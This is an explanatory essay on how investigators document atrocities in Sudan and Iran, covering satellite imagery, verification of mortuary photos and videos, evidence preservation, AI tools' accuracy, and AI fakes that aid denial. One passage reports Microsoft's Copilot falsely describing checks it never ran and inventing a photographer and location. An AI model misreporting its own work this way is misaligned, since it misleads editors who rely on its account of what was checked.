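Deaths are hard to count from satellite images because bodies in a pile overlap and a cluster's area depends on how the bodies lie. In *Written Testimony* (Raymond, 2026), the lab's director says its estimate of at least 60,000 deaths in El Fasher also draws on sources on the ground, UN figures and Sudanese journalists. Spread over 150 clusters, that total would average 400 bodies each, so the visible piles alone cannot support the estimate. In CJR's *How Bloodstains Photographed from Space Brought Attention to a Forgotten War* (2026), Raymond says the lab does not "replace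 witness testimony" but can work where nobody has access on the ground.

Gaps between images also make attacks hard to date. If a village is intact in one image and burnt in the next usable one two months later, the attack could have happened on any day in between. To link it to a particular unit, an investigator then needs a heat detection, a video or a witness to narrow the date.

### Cost, cloud and withheld images

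Free satellite images are sharp enough to show many burnt villages, but not bodies. To find bodies, investigators depend on images from a handful of companies. Dietrich and colleagues point out that these companies often release sharp images for free after natural disasters, but usually not during wars, and that regular coverage of a whole conflict zone costs more than humanitarian organisations can afford. Governments can pay, but their funding may come with constraints. Raymond says the Yale lab declined further funding from the US State Department in January 2024 so that it could warn about El Fasher independently, and it has since relied on private donors.

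Clouds limit optical satellite images most in the rainy season. In Darfur, rain also makes many roads impassable, and Raymond's team expected the RSF to wait for the dry season before advancing on El Fasher. Attackers who depend on pickup trucks may therefore move when skies are clearest. Eastern Congo is cloudy for much of the year, so investigators can't count on clear skies during an attack there. Radar works through clouds, but the free radar images are too coarse to show a grave.

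Governments can also cut off access to commercial satellite images. In March 2025 the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to such images through a US government service. A wider restriction followed in 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Planet Labs first delayed its images of the Middle East by 96 hours, then by 14 days, and then withheld them indefinitely, including those taken since 9 March, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that Planet announced the indefinite hold on 4 April and said the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do the same. Planet had restored its Middle East images by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026).

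Companies find such requests hard to refuse. The American government is "their biggest customer", says Ollie Ballinger, who monitors wars by satellite, in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026). The restriction also covered places where the government had an interest in what the images showed. In the war's first days, before the Pentagon had given details, CNN published images of a command post in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members (CJR, *Blind Spots*, 2026).

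Investigators still had free images from European satellites. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* includes a Sentinel image from 13 March that clearly shows smoke from a burning port. At ten metres per pixel, such an image can confirm a large fire but is too coarse to count the vehicles outside a detention centre.

The 2026 restriction did not extend to Sudan. If a 14-day delay had applied there, the first images of El Fasher after its capture would have reached the lab on 9 November. The archive would still have preserved the evidence for a court, but a warning about people then trying to flee would have come two weeks late. The lab used images from Airbus, a European company, and Vantor, an American one. Using suppliers in different countries offers some protection against a single government's request to restrict images.

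### When publication endangers civilians

Publishing some images could endanger the people they are meant to protect. On 17 November 2026, as the Sudanese army approached El Nahud, a city in West Kordofan, the lab confirmed that the army had bombarded vehicles and buildings there, including structures in residential areas, and that many civilians were still in the city. The lab usually publishes detailed images to support such findings, but this time it withheld the locations and pictures of damage because of the danger to civilians, according to allAfrica's *Yale Lab Confirms Saf Strafing En Nahud, West Kordofan* (2026).

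An attacker could use a labelled image to learn which buildings people are using, whether the last strike hit its target and which roads are still open. Exit routes are especially sensitive. In January 2026 the lab reported new earthworks on the main roads out of El Obeid, another city in Kordofan, but gave few details, citing civilian safety (allAfrica, *Possible Siege Preparations Around North Kordofan Capital, El Obeid*, 2026). The risk depends partly on what the armed group already knows. A militia without drones could learn much more from a published image than a force that has its own.

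Automated mapping makes this problem harder to manage. The Yale lab's analysts can leave a location out of a report, but the Ukrainian damage tool lets users map any area they choose. The tool shows damage in ten-metre squares, which reveal less than a sharp photograph, and the data it uses are already public. An equally open tool that found vehicles or crowds in the sharpest images would be much more dangerous.

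Withholding an image also prevents outsiders from checking the finding and makes it easier for the accused party to dismiss. A lab can reduce these problems by giving the full evidence to people who need it and publishing only the general finding. The Yale lab shared its December 2025 report on El Fasher with the International Criminal Court and the United Nations, according to Sudan Tribune. A lab could also publish withheld images once the civilians have left or the fighting has moved on.

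## Verifying photos, videos and testimony

A phone can record what a satellite misses, such as faces, wounds, uniforms and names. But a clip that spreads online during a massacre may come from another country or an earlier year. During Iran's protests in January 2026, old and unrelated videos were the main falsehoods that BBC Verify, the BBC's verification unit, had to debunk. Its journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh explains this in *How BBC Experts Confirmed Hundreds Killed in Iran's Protest Crackdown* (2026), an interview for the Global Investigative Journalism Network.

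### How investigators check a recording

Investigators usually begin by looking for the earliest copy of a photo or video. Reverse image search tools reduce a picture to a digital fingerprint based on its colours, shapes and textures, then look for matches among the pictures they have indexed. If a clip supposedly filmed this week was already online in 2019, the stated date is wrong. Finding no earlier copy proves much less, because people may have shared the file privately before anyone posted it. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a guide from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), therefore recommends the phrase "first copy found online".

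The next task is geolocation, or finding where the image was recorded. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs* describes how Radu Casapu, the world champion of GeoGuessr, works out the location of street photos in the game. He begins with roads and electricity poles, which often look the same throughout a country, and then turns to vegetation, landscape and architecture. Trees that looked like eucalyptus, for example, suggested northern Portugal or Galicia in Spain. An investigator also has to find the exact spot, by matching several features with a satellite image. A gate, a bend in the road and a water tower in the right arrangement are probably not a coincidence, though a matching gate alone could be.

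Dates are often harder. Many files lose their embedded date and location when people upload them, so investigators look for clues in the picture, such as shadows:

sun's height above the horizon = arctan(object's height ÷ shadow's length)

Shadows in a photo or video can give a good estimate of the time of day but are much less useful for finding the date. If a two-metre post in Tehran casts a 3.5-metre shadow on level ground, the sun is about 30 degrees above the horizon. On 10 January it reaches that height about 75 minutes before and after solar noon, and the shadow's direction shows whether it was morning or afternoon. But the sun follows the same path on about 1 December, and its path changes so little in midwinter that an error of a degree and a half in the sun's measured position would allow any date from late November to mid-January.

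Investigators then compare the recording with independent material. Footage that two people filmed separately in the same courtyard counts as two sources, but reposts of one clip don't add any. Investigators also ask who supplied the file, how that person got it, and whether they have links to a party in the conflict. Knowing who filmed a clip helps, but OHCHR does not consider it essential, because the content alone may establish that the clip is authentic.

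### What the Berkeley Protocol requires

OHCHR wrote the Berkeley Protocol with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. It covers six phases: searching online, deciding what is worth collecting, collecting it, preserving it, verifying it and analysing it. The protocol is guidance, and each court has its own rules.

For use in court, investigators should save at least the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the whole page. OHCHR also recommends saving the original media file, any embedded data, relevant comments, and a record of who collected the item and on which machine.

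Each file should also have a hash, a string of characters that a program calculates from the file's contents. With SHA-256, a common method, changing a single pixel produces a completely different 64-character string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. An investigator can record the hash on the day of collection and recalculate it years later at trial. If the two match, the file is unchanged. The hash doesn't show what happened to the file before collection, so a fabricated video can still have a perfect record of handling.

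Investigators keep one untouched copy as evidence and analyze other copies. They log everyone who has held the file, when, and what they did with it, a record called the chain of custody. The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters* says the International Criminal Court's technical protocol requires this chain in chronological order, along with the identity of the source and details of the original author and recipient.

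Courts need all this because a defendant can challenge every step. A newsroom can protect its source, publish its conclusion and rely on its reputation, but a judge has to be able to test the evidence without taking the investigator's word for it, because a conviction can send someone to prison. The head of an investigation may have to explain in court how the team searched, which tools it used and why it left material out. OHCHR also requires reports to include evidence that favours the accused and to describe gaps in the data.

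### The photographs from a Tehran mortuary

In January 2026 Iran's security forces killed protesters and bystanders across the country, probably thousands, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Little footage got out because the authorities had shut down the internet. On 10 January a video began to circulate that showed bodies at what looked like the Kahrizak forensic centre, south of Tehran. A day later Vahid Online, an activist who publishes footage from Iranians, posted 12 videos, apparently from the same site.

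Eurovision News Spotlight, the European Broadcasting Union's verification network, asked the activist where the videos came from. The sender had received them from a friend, so the network could not establish who had filmed them, as it acknowledges in *Inside Kahrizak*. It had to rely on the contents of the videos. The buildings matched an architectural rendering of the centre and, according to the network's *The data stays on* (2026), satellite images. A green logo on a body bag resembled that of Behesht-e Zahra, Tehran's main cemetery. A monitor in one clip showed photographs of the dead marked 9 January, which countered claims that the footage came from earlier protests.

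On 11 January Iranian state television broadcast its own report from the centre and mainly blamed "rioters" for the deaths. A photograph that emerged the next day showed the same site. The match helped to confirm the location, because the broadcaster had no motive to help the activists.

The network verified three later clips by comparing them with the earlier ones. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Iran crackdown* (2026) lists the matches: the brickwork, a blue sheet under the bodies, a bare tree near a truck, and a man in the same jacket working at the truck's doors. The network could not verify the sound. This method is quick, but a mistake in the first verification would carry over to every later clip.

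BBC Verify had counted about 186 bodies in one video and about 178 in another when someone offered it 392 photographs from inside the mortuary. The photographs showed fewer than 392 people because relatives had photographed some of the most badly injured bodies from several angles to help with identification. The team could distinguish 326 people, including 18 women, according to The Independent, but it didn't have names for most of the 326.

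More than 100 of the photographs included a handwritten date, 9 January, according to CJR's *Shayan Sardarizadeh on Identifying the Victims of Iran's Deadly Protest Crackdown* (2026). The room layout, tags and handwriting resembled those in six or seven videos from the centre. The team could read at least a first name or surname on about 28 labels. It compared these with the names of people reported killed and with evidence of funerals. It had found five matches by publication and found more later.

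The matches linked the photographs to deaths that other people had reported separately, which a comparison with more mortuary footage could not do. There were only five matches among 326 people, and a surname alone would be weak evidence. Together with the dates, the wounds and the layout, however, the matches make a strong case that the photographs were genuine. The team concluded that the people in them had most likely died in the crackdown, but the photographs did not show who had shot them.

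### Why the body counts differ

Several groups counted the dead at Kahrizak, using different material.

| Who counted | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BBC Verify | Two videos | About 186 and about 178 bodies |
| Amnesty International (2026) | Five videos, allowing for duplicates | At least 205 body bags |
| Human Rights Watch | Three videos from 11–13 January | At least 400 bodies or body bags |
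| BBC Verify | 392 photographs | 326 people |
| Factnameh (2026) | Serial numbers on body bags | At least 947 bodies registered by 9 January |

These figures should not be added together, because the same body may appear in several videos and photographs. The first four are also likely to be too low. Human Rights Watch points out that bodies lay on top of one another, and no camera covered the entire site the whole time.

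Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking project, avoided the problem by using the mortuary's numbering. State television had explained that each body receives the next number in an annual series, and its report showed number 11,607 for a routine death from 7 January. A social media video from 9 January showed number 12,554, which is 947 higher.

The starting figure is plausible. Iran's calendar year begins in March, so 7 January was day 293, and 11,607 bodies in 293 days is just under 40 a day, close to the normal rate of 40 to 50 given by state television. At that rate, 80 to 150 of the 947 would have arrived even without a crackdown, leaving roughly 800 to 870 more than usual. This estimate depends on one high serial number and the date of one video, although Factnameh found similarly high numbers in other videos from that day. The numbers in the state's own broadcast alone still give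 a difference of 559.

### Checking testimony

Witnesses can describe events that nobody filmed. Between 12 and 14 January, Human Rights Watch spoke to 21 people, including witnesses, victims' relatives and medical workers, and analysed 51 verified photographs and videos. Independent forensic experts also reviewed images of injuries.

Its report distinguishes people who saw an event from people who heard about it. One person who went to the cemetery to identify a body estimated from the size of the halls that they held 1,500 to 2,000 bodies. This is first-hand testimony, but the number is a rough guess. Another person said that her sister had seen a friend shot in the head from behind. That account is second-hand but specific, so an investigator could look for the sister, the friend's medical records and other witnesses.

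People can also give false testimony under pressure. Iranian authorities forced some families of dead protesters to say that their relatives had belonged to the Basij, a pro-government force, before they would return the bodies. An investigator who relied on public statements would count those protesters as members of the security forces. A relative may tell the truth only in private, to someone they trust to protect them.

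Some material remains uncertain even after careful work. Human Rights Watch could not establish the location of a video said to show men firing at protesters in Mashhad. Experts working with WITNESS found no significant signs of AI manipulation, but they could not rule out other changes because the video had already been slowed down. Human Rights Watch described the video and reported these doubts.

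### What AI can do for an investigator

In his two interviews, Sardarizadeh describes people comparing details and doesn't mention any AI tool being used in the mortuary investigation. AI could still help with similar work. Researchers have tested its ability to guess locations more thoroughly than its ability to do other parts of this work.

In June 2025 the investigative group Bellingcat tested language models on 25 of its own holiday photos, from every continent. Two months later it repeated the test with 20 of the photos and 24 models, scoring each answer from 0 to 10. Google's AI Mode did best, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, and was the only model to identify a beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. Most older models had named a different Dutch town, while the newer GPT-5 models placed the beach in France. Overall, GPT-5 was clearly worse than o4-mini-high,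 an earlier OpenAI model. Companies have since replaced these models, but because a newer model can do worse than an older one, investigators would be wise to test each new version before relying on it.

Geolocation accuracy also seems to depend on the type of picture. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) found 61 percent accuracy on images resembling social media posts but poor results on generic street scenes. *Dataset of News Articles with Provenance Metadata* (Peterka and Bohacek, 2025) tested whether six language models could judge if a photo's origin fitted the news article it accompanied, and found promising results for location but weaker ones for date and time.

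By early 2026, large commercial AI models could guess a scene's location about as well as champions of GeoGuessr, a location-guessing game, but were worse at explaining which details had led to their guesses. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared the models with champions who wrote 800 explanations for 500 scenes. A journalist can use an unexplained guess as a lead and look for the spot on a satellite map. In court, an investigator would need to present the matching features, and the guess itself would be worth little.

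There is much less measured evidence for AI's other uses in this work. Just Security reports that investigators use technology to sort digital evidence from Myanmar and Syria for criminal cases. Suppose 200 of 200,000 clips in an archive show a particular rocket, and a program finds 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. Investigators would have to watch about 2,180 clips, 180 of which would show the rocket. They would avoid 99 percent of the viewing, much of it distressing. False alarms matter less here than in forecasting, because a person can dismiss one in seconds. But the program would miss 20 clips that show the rocket, and one of those might show who fired it or help clear a suspect.

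Software can also find duplicates. A hash identifies only exact copies, so programs use looser fingerprints to recognise a clip after someone has cropped or compressed it. Deciding whether two different photographs show the same injured person is much harder. OHCHR warns that identifying people from their features usually needs a trained forensic expert.

Machine translation lets a small team search testimony in languages its members don't read. But a Persian name can have several spellings in English, so a program may miss a match or link two different people. Someone who knows the language should check any name an investigation depends on.

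### Confident mistakes and weak eyesight

The Tow Center at Columbia University gave seven chatbots ten published news photographs and asked for the place, date and photographer. Only 14 of 280 answers got all three right, according to CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025). GPT-5 did best, at just over a quarter. A fact-checker could have found the answers fairly quickly with a reverse image search, but most of the chatbots wrote a description of the photo and searched for that. One mistook a kitchen damaged by an earthquake in Morocco for one in Ukraine because its description, "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen", fit both.

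When asked about a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, Microsoft's Copilot falsely described extracting embedded data, running three reverse image searches and analysing the position of the sun. It named John Smith as the photographer and Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow as the location. An invented report like this is more dangerous than a plain wrong answer because it lists the checks a careful editor would ask for. Every chatbot also labelled at least one of the ten real photographs as AI-generated.

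Those chatbots date from 2025. Today's models are much better but still make mistakes on simple visual tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into sets of four similar questions. It measured accuracy on a single try and how often a model got all four questions in a set right on four tries each.

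| Model | One try, all questions | All 16 tries correct, vision questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 62.4% |

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers across all the models. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 percent of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 percent). Partly hidden objects often caused errors. More reasoning time did little to improve performance on vision. Gemini 4 Carbon's score rose by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 3 points on vision when it used high instead of low effort. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test with 2,876 questions, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy.

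These weaknesses are serious for mortuary footage, where an investigator has to count overlapping bodies and compare the positions of walls and trees. But the results do not give an error rate for such footage. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly, so ordinary pictures should cause fewer errors. Individual volunteers answered 91 percent of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' average across the full set.

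A person who counts the bodies separately, before seeing the model's answer, is probably a better check than a second run of the same model. Roughly half of the models' shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, so asking again would not have revealed the mistake. People and models also tended to struggle with different kinds of question.

### Where investigators save time

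Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat, quoted in Willison (2025), compared the change AI brings to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one, which speeds up the work but still leaves the cook to check the result. The comparison fits the evidence on using AI to search, sort, translate and suggest places to look.

In the Tow Center's tests, most chatbots could read out-of-focus signs in a photograph of a Los Angeles protest, which helped them find the exact location. The investigator then has to confirm the location on a map. OHCHR advises investigators to record the name and version of any automated tool they use for monitoring, along with their inputs.

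In the mortuary investigation, a model might have suggested readings of the handwritten labels and searched social media for the names, but the team would still have had to check each reading against the photograph. Using AI to sharpen an illegible label would be a mistake, because it could fill in plausible letters and produce the name of someone who is still alive. Sardarizadeh gives a similar warning about people who used AI to make real protest footage more dramatic, which can change what a picture shows.

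The slowest part was getting the evidence out of Iran, and AI could have done little about that. People carried videos across the border or sent them through illegal satellite connections, and someone trusted the BBC enough to offer it the photographs. Sardarizadeh will not say how the team obtained them, because doing so could put somebody at serious risk.

The same risk limits which tools a team can use. Uploading leaked photographs to a commercial chatbot gives a copy to the company that runs it, and OHCHR warns that companies may give in to government pressure for private information. A team can avoid this by running a model on its own computers, but that model may be much less accurate. The small downloadable models that Talreja and colleagues tested explained a photo's location only slightly better than a language model that was given the location but not the picture.

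## How fabricated images help deny real killings

In January 2026, while journalists were verifying footage from the Kahrizak mortuary, supporters of the Iranian government used a fake picture of it to dismiss a genuine one. This is an example of the liar's dividend, a term the legal scholars Chesney and Citron coined in 2018.

People can distort the record of atrocities by inventing one that never happened, or by using a fake picture of a real one to discredit genuine pictures of it. They can also call a genuine picture fake without producing any fakes, or "enhance" it with AI until it looks false. A fact-checker who exposes an invented atrocity has largely solved the problem, but exposing a fake picture of a real massacre can help the people who deny the massacre.

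### Inventing an atrocity

On 15 March 2024 Jonny Gould, an Israeli news presenter, shared a recording in which the head of Sudan's army, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking group, found that the voices were AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) classifies 106 of the most-liked replies to Gould's post. About 82 percent expressed distrust and 9 percent trust.

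People who distrusted the recording rarely did so because they had spotted the forgery. Of the reasons for distrust that Mohamed recorded, 37 percent were doubts about Gould's reputation or motives, and only 10 percent concerned AI. Some commenters accepted the recording as real and defended the order, arguing that the army should use the buildings before the RSF bombed them. The forgery could also help al-Burhan later, because he could cite it to dismiss a genuine recording of such an order.

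A fabricated video can also make a real attack look harmless. When Israel bombed Tehran's Evin prison in June 2025, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of a precise strike on the gates. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, reports that AI probably produced the video, which contained still images of the gates from a 2021 article. The actual bombing killed residents and commuters near the prison, and the casualties also included relatives who had come to visit prisoners or post bail.

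### Using a fake to discredit a real photograph

The fake picture of Kahrizak showed hundreds of bodies in piles, and many people shared it before fact-checkers identified it as AI-generated. France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre of protesters* (2026) reports that pro-government accounts then cited the fake to cast doubt on a real photograph of a young woman mourning at the mortuary. France 24 confirmed the real photograph's location by comparing it with verified videos and a satellite image.

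The accounts' argument was weak because people fake pictures of real events as well as imaginary ones. Other footage showed bodies in the courtyard, and the fake picture was no reason to doubt that they were there. But a viewer who sees both pictures in the same feed may remember only that "the mortuary photo" was fake.

In *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, Alimardani and Rigot (2026) describe how, in April 2024, unknown people used AI to add a third leg to an injured man in a real photograph from Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Others then shared the altered picture as proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. The investigator Tal Hagin found the original, but the altered version kept circulating.

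Fakes can also come from people who sympathise with the victims. On 28 February 2026 a missile strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 170 people, most of them children, according to Iranian officials. Preliminary investigations found that the United States was probably responsible. Zarah Sultana, a British member of parliament, was among those who shared a picture of parents leaning over their children's body bags. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found that the picture was fake. The account that posted the earliest known copy said it had shared the image "symbolically" to reflect the scale of the tragedy. Iran's embassy in Austria posted a picture of a child's bloody backpack, and PolitiFact reports that this picture was also AI-generated. Iranian state media already had pictures of the graves, so the fakes added nothing to the evidence and gave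 sceptics a reason to doubt it.

Other people use fake pictures of real killings for their own purposes. In April 2026 the pro-Israel commentator Eyal Yakoby posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran, supposedly from the January crackdown. Alimardani and Rigot think he wanted to strengthen the case for the war on Iran. Full Fact's *Fake image of people cleaning blood off street in Iran shared online* found that users had shared the picture thousands of times. It added that Iranian authorities really had killed thousands of people that month, but a reader who saw only the word "fake" would miss this.

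Even photo agencies can pass on fabricated images. The German broadcaster DW found that the agency SalamPix had distributed an AI-generated picture of an armed man, captioned as showing Iranian forces firing on protesters on 8 January. Editors tend to check agency pictures less strictly than anonymous posts, so a fake from an agency could do more damage once exposed.

### Calling real evidence fake

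After the Minab strike, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some accounts run by Iranians abroad who oppose the government immediately called it AI-generated. Later verification confirmed it was authentic. Alimardani and Rigot point out that the Iranian state has long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication, and that its opponents were now treating its evidence the same way.

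*Iran's internet blackout as media event* (Almasi, 2026) describes a more usual case from two months earlier, in which defenders of the Iranian government dismissed videos of the January crackdown as fake, old or AI-generated, and said nobody could verify the victims' identities. When the scale of the killing became undeniable, they blamed foreign agents and shadowy armed groups. The two stories contradict each other, since the videos can't be fabrications if they show foreign agents killing people.

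People who make such accusations may sincerely believe them. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when users of the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation, and he spent hours proving he was real. His accusers had pointed to garbled English embroidered on his blanket. AI-generated pictures often contain misspelt text, but so do cheap mass-produced textiles.

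In May 2025 a video showed Palestinians queuing and cheering at an aid site run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, which the United States and Israel backed. Critics called it AI-generated, but Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, found no sign that it was. Alimardani and Rigot regard the video as real footage used for propaganda, because it suggested that Palestinians welcomed the foundation even though people had been killed while seeking food at its sites. The critics had good reason to distrust the foundation, but wrongly calling the video fake distracted from the stronger criticism that it was propaganda.

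### Enhancing a picture until it looks false

AI enhancement tools invent plausible detail, so a sharpened picture of a real event can contain obvious errors. *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* (Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick, 2026) describes a sharp photograph of an American pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet. In it, the pilot had only four fingers on each hand, and the file carried an invisible watermark from Google's AI. Yet a video and satellite images confirmed the scene, and journalists at the news agency AFP found a blurry earlier copy that appeared to be real and that someone had apparently sharpened.

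A viewer who noticed the missing fingers could reasonably have concluded that the whole event was invented. An enhanced picture may also mislead people about the event itself. AI made the flames and smoke much larger in a picture of a real fire near Erbil airport in Iraq. After federal immigration agents shot Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, someone used AI to enhance a grainy frame of him holding a phone, and some users thought the enhanced version showed a weapon.

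Retouching real photos with AI can also put living people at risk. In *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic*, Alimardani (2026) describes how people who claimed to be defending women imprisoned in Iran and facing possible death sentences circulated real portraits of them that AI had retouched until they looked artificial, often beside portraits of women who did not exist. She argues that this made the real prisoners' cases harder to defend.

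### Who makes and uses the fakes

All sides in these conflicts have used fabricated images or false accusations of fabrication. NewsGuard, an American company that tracks disinformation, identified seven AI-generated videos of the January protests, some from supporters of Iran's government and some from opponents. *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction* (Chopra, 2026) reports that the videos had about 3.5 million views in total. One showed women smashing a vehicle of the pro-government Basij force, and others showed large pro-government rallies.

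Some makers label their work, but the label can disappear when others copy it. DW's *Fact check* (2026) traced a video of a huge crowd holding up phone lights to an Instagram user who said she had made it with AI because the protests inspired her. Her post had more than 60 million views. Many people then downloaded the video and reposted it without the label.

These cases don't show that all sides fabricate equally often, because fact-checkers mostly examine posts that spread widely. A government accused of killing protesters benefits when people doubt images in general, while the protesters' families need people to believe specific ones. A fake made by the families' supporters can therefore help the government more than it helps the families.

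### How fakes weaken a real video

An invented example shows how much damage this could do. Suppose a monitoring group hears that soldiers have massacred the people of a village. In the group's experience, one such report in ten is true, so it starts with a 10 percent probability, called the prior, that this one is true. Then a video appears that seems to show the massacre. Assume such videos appear after 80 percent of real massacres and with 1 percent of false reports, for example because someone has relabelled old footage.

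Of 1,000 reports, 100 are true and 80 of those come with a video. The other 900 are false and 9 of those come with a video. The group's belief should therefore rise to 80 ÷ (80 + 9), or 90 percent. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

belief after video = (prior × a) ÷ [prior × a + (1 − prior) × b]

Here a is the chance of seeing such a video if the massacre happened, and b is the chance if it didn't.

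If AI makes fakes so easy that 20 percent of false reports come with a convincing video, there will be 180 fake videos instead of 9. The group's confidence in a report with a convincing video then reaches only 80 ÷ (80 + 180), or 31 percent. A real video is therefore much weaker evidence than before, even though its quality hasn't changed.

More videos can offset the doubt that fabricated images create, if the videos are independent. Each one multiplies the odds that a massacre occurred by 80 ÷ 20, or 4. The odds start at 1 to 9 and reach 64 to 9 after three videos.

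| Evidence | Chance of it if the report is true | Chance of it if the report is false | Belief in the massacre |
|---|---|---|---|
| One video, fakes rare | 80% | 1% | 90% |
| One video, fakes common | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Two independent videos, fakes common | 64% | 4% | 64% |
| Three independent videos, fakes common | 51% | 0.8% | 88% |

If a thousand accounts repost the same clip, belief should stay at 31 percent, because the copies are not independent evidence. Three different clips from one anonymous source may also leave it unchanged, since whoever could fabricate one could fabricate the others.

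Checking a single video can raise belief in a report as much as finding two more videos. Suppose the group's checks confirm 75 percent of genuine videos and mistakenly confirm 5 percent of fakes. Of the 1,000 reports, 60 true ones and 9 false ones would have a confirmed video, so confirmation would raise belief to 87 percent. If the group can't confirm the video, belief falls to about 10 percent, where it started, even though the checks would fail to confirm 20 of the 80 genuine videos.

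A communications blackout makes that outcome more likely. Farhad Souzanchi, who edits Factnameh, told DW that videos from Iran were very hard to verify during the shutdown because his team needed other material to compare them with. A blackout also keeps the public from seeing the second and third videos.

The damage depends on how common people believe fakes to be, and they may overestimate it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point with a similar calculation that measures the liar's dividend as one minus the credibility of a genuine recording. If we apply this measure to belief in the invented massacre, the dividend rises from 10 to 69 percent. In Sudan, Mohamed found few AI-generated fakes in social media feeds but widespread suspicion of them.

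If a government would deny a massacre whether or not it had committed one, its denial alone should not change an observer's estimate of whether the massacre happened. The denial works only if it persuades people that fakes are common, and a recently exposed fake helps it do that.

Real audiences are less careful than the imaginary monitoring group, and often accept or reject a video according to which side they support, as many of the people who replied to Gould did. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws on research into fake news to suggest that the main harm is giving people who already want to reject a genuine video a respectable reason to do so.

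### Experiments on the liar's dividend

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether false claims of fakery work. The researchers ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant saw a real text or video story about one of four politicians (two Democrats and two Republicans) who had said something insensitive or embarrassing.

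In four of the experiments, the politician then either said nothing or falsely claimed that the story was fake. Politicians who made this claim either stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more or blamed political opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

| False claim | Extra support after a text | Extra support after a video |
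|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can tell what is true" | 0.17 standard deviations | No significant effect in either test |
| "My opponents are behind this" | 0.21 standard deviations | None in 2021, 0.14 in 2022 |

By the usual standards in political psychology, an effect of 0.1 is small and 0.2 is medium. In the first experiment, 44 percent of people who read the text and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw a false claim. Trust in the media did not change significantly in any of these four experiments.

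The weak results for video are reassuring but old. The last experiment took place in November 2022, before realistic video generators were widely available. Between the two video tests, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 percent. The only significant video result came from the later test, although that test took place just after an election, when partisan feeling may have been unusually strong.

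Claiming fakery may also have worked no better than a plain denial. In another of the experiments, politicians who claimed fakery gained 0.10 standard deviations more support than those who apologized. They gained 0.06 more than those who simply denied the story, a difference that was not statistically significant. The same researchers found separately that a fact-check could cancel the gain from lying.

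None of these experiments concerned atrocities. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) also used political incidents when they compared false deepfake claims with apologies as responses to video evidence. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) report in *Echoes of Doubt* that generative AI decreases believability, but they also focus on political disinformation. False deepfake claims could be more or less effective when the video shows an atrocity. Viewers might be slower to excuse a massacre than a rude remark, but they usually know far less about a distant village than about their own politicians.

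Mohamed's study of Sudan is closer to a war setting, though it also covers a political scandal. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that an authentic leaked recording of him and two other men was AI-generated. Of 105 popular replies, 91 percent expressed distrust of his statement and 2 percent accepted it. Commenters who doubted him most often argued that AI could not yet imitate overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang. That argument was sensible in 2023, but it gets weaker as voice generators improve.

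Courts have more time than the public to examine a claim of fakery. According to the Academy of Social Sciences' *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, TRUE, a research project compiling a database of court cases in 2025, had not yet seen anyone dismiss real evidence as fake in proceedings over mass atrocities. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) warns that an accused person at the International Criminal Court could benefit from such a claim even if it didn't persuade the judges. If a commander said that AI had cloned his voice in a recorded order, for example, the prosecution would have to spend time and money proving that the recording was genuine.

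### Is a short delay enough?

Alimardani and Rigot argue that fakes can help deny real killings even if they are later exposed: "They only have to create an interval of doubt." On this view, even if fact-checkers judge every image correctly, disbelief has already spread by the time they expose a fake or confirm a real picture. Some people will continue to suspect that the massacre was staged.

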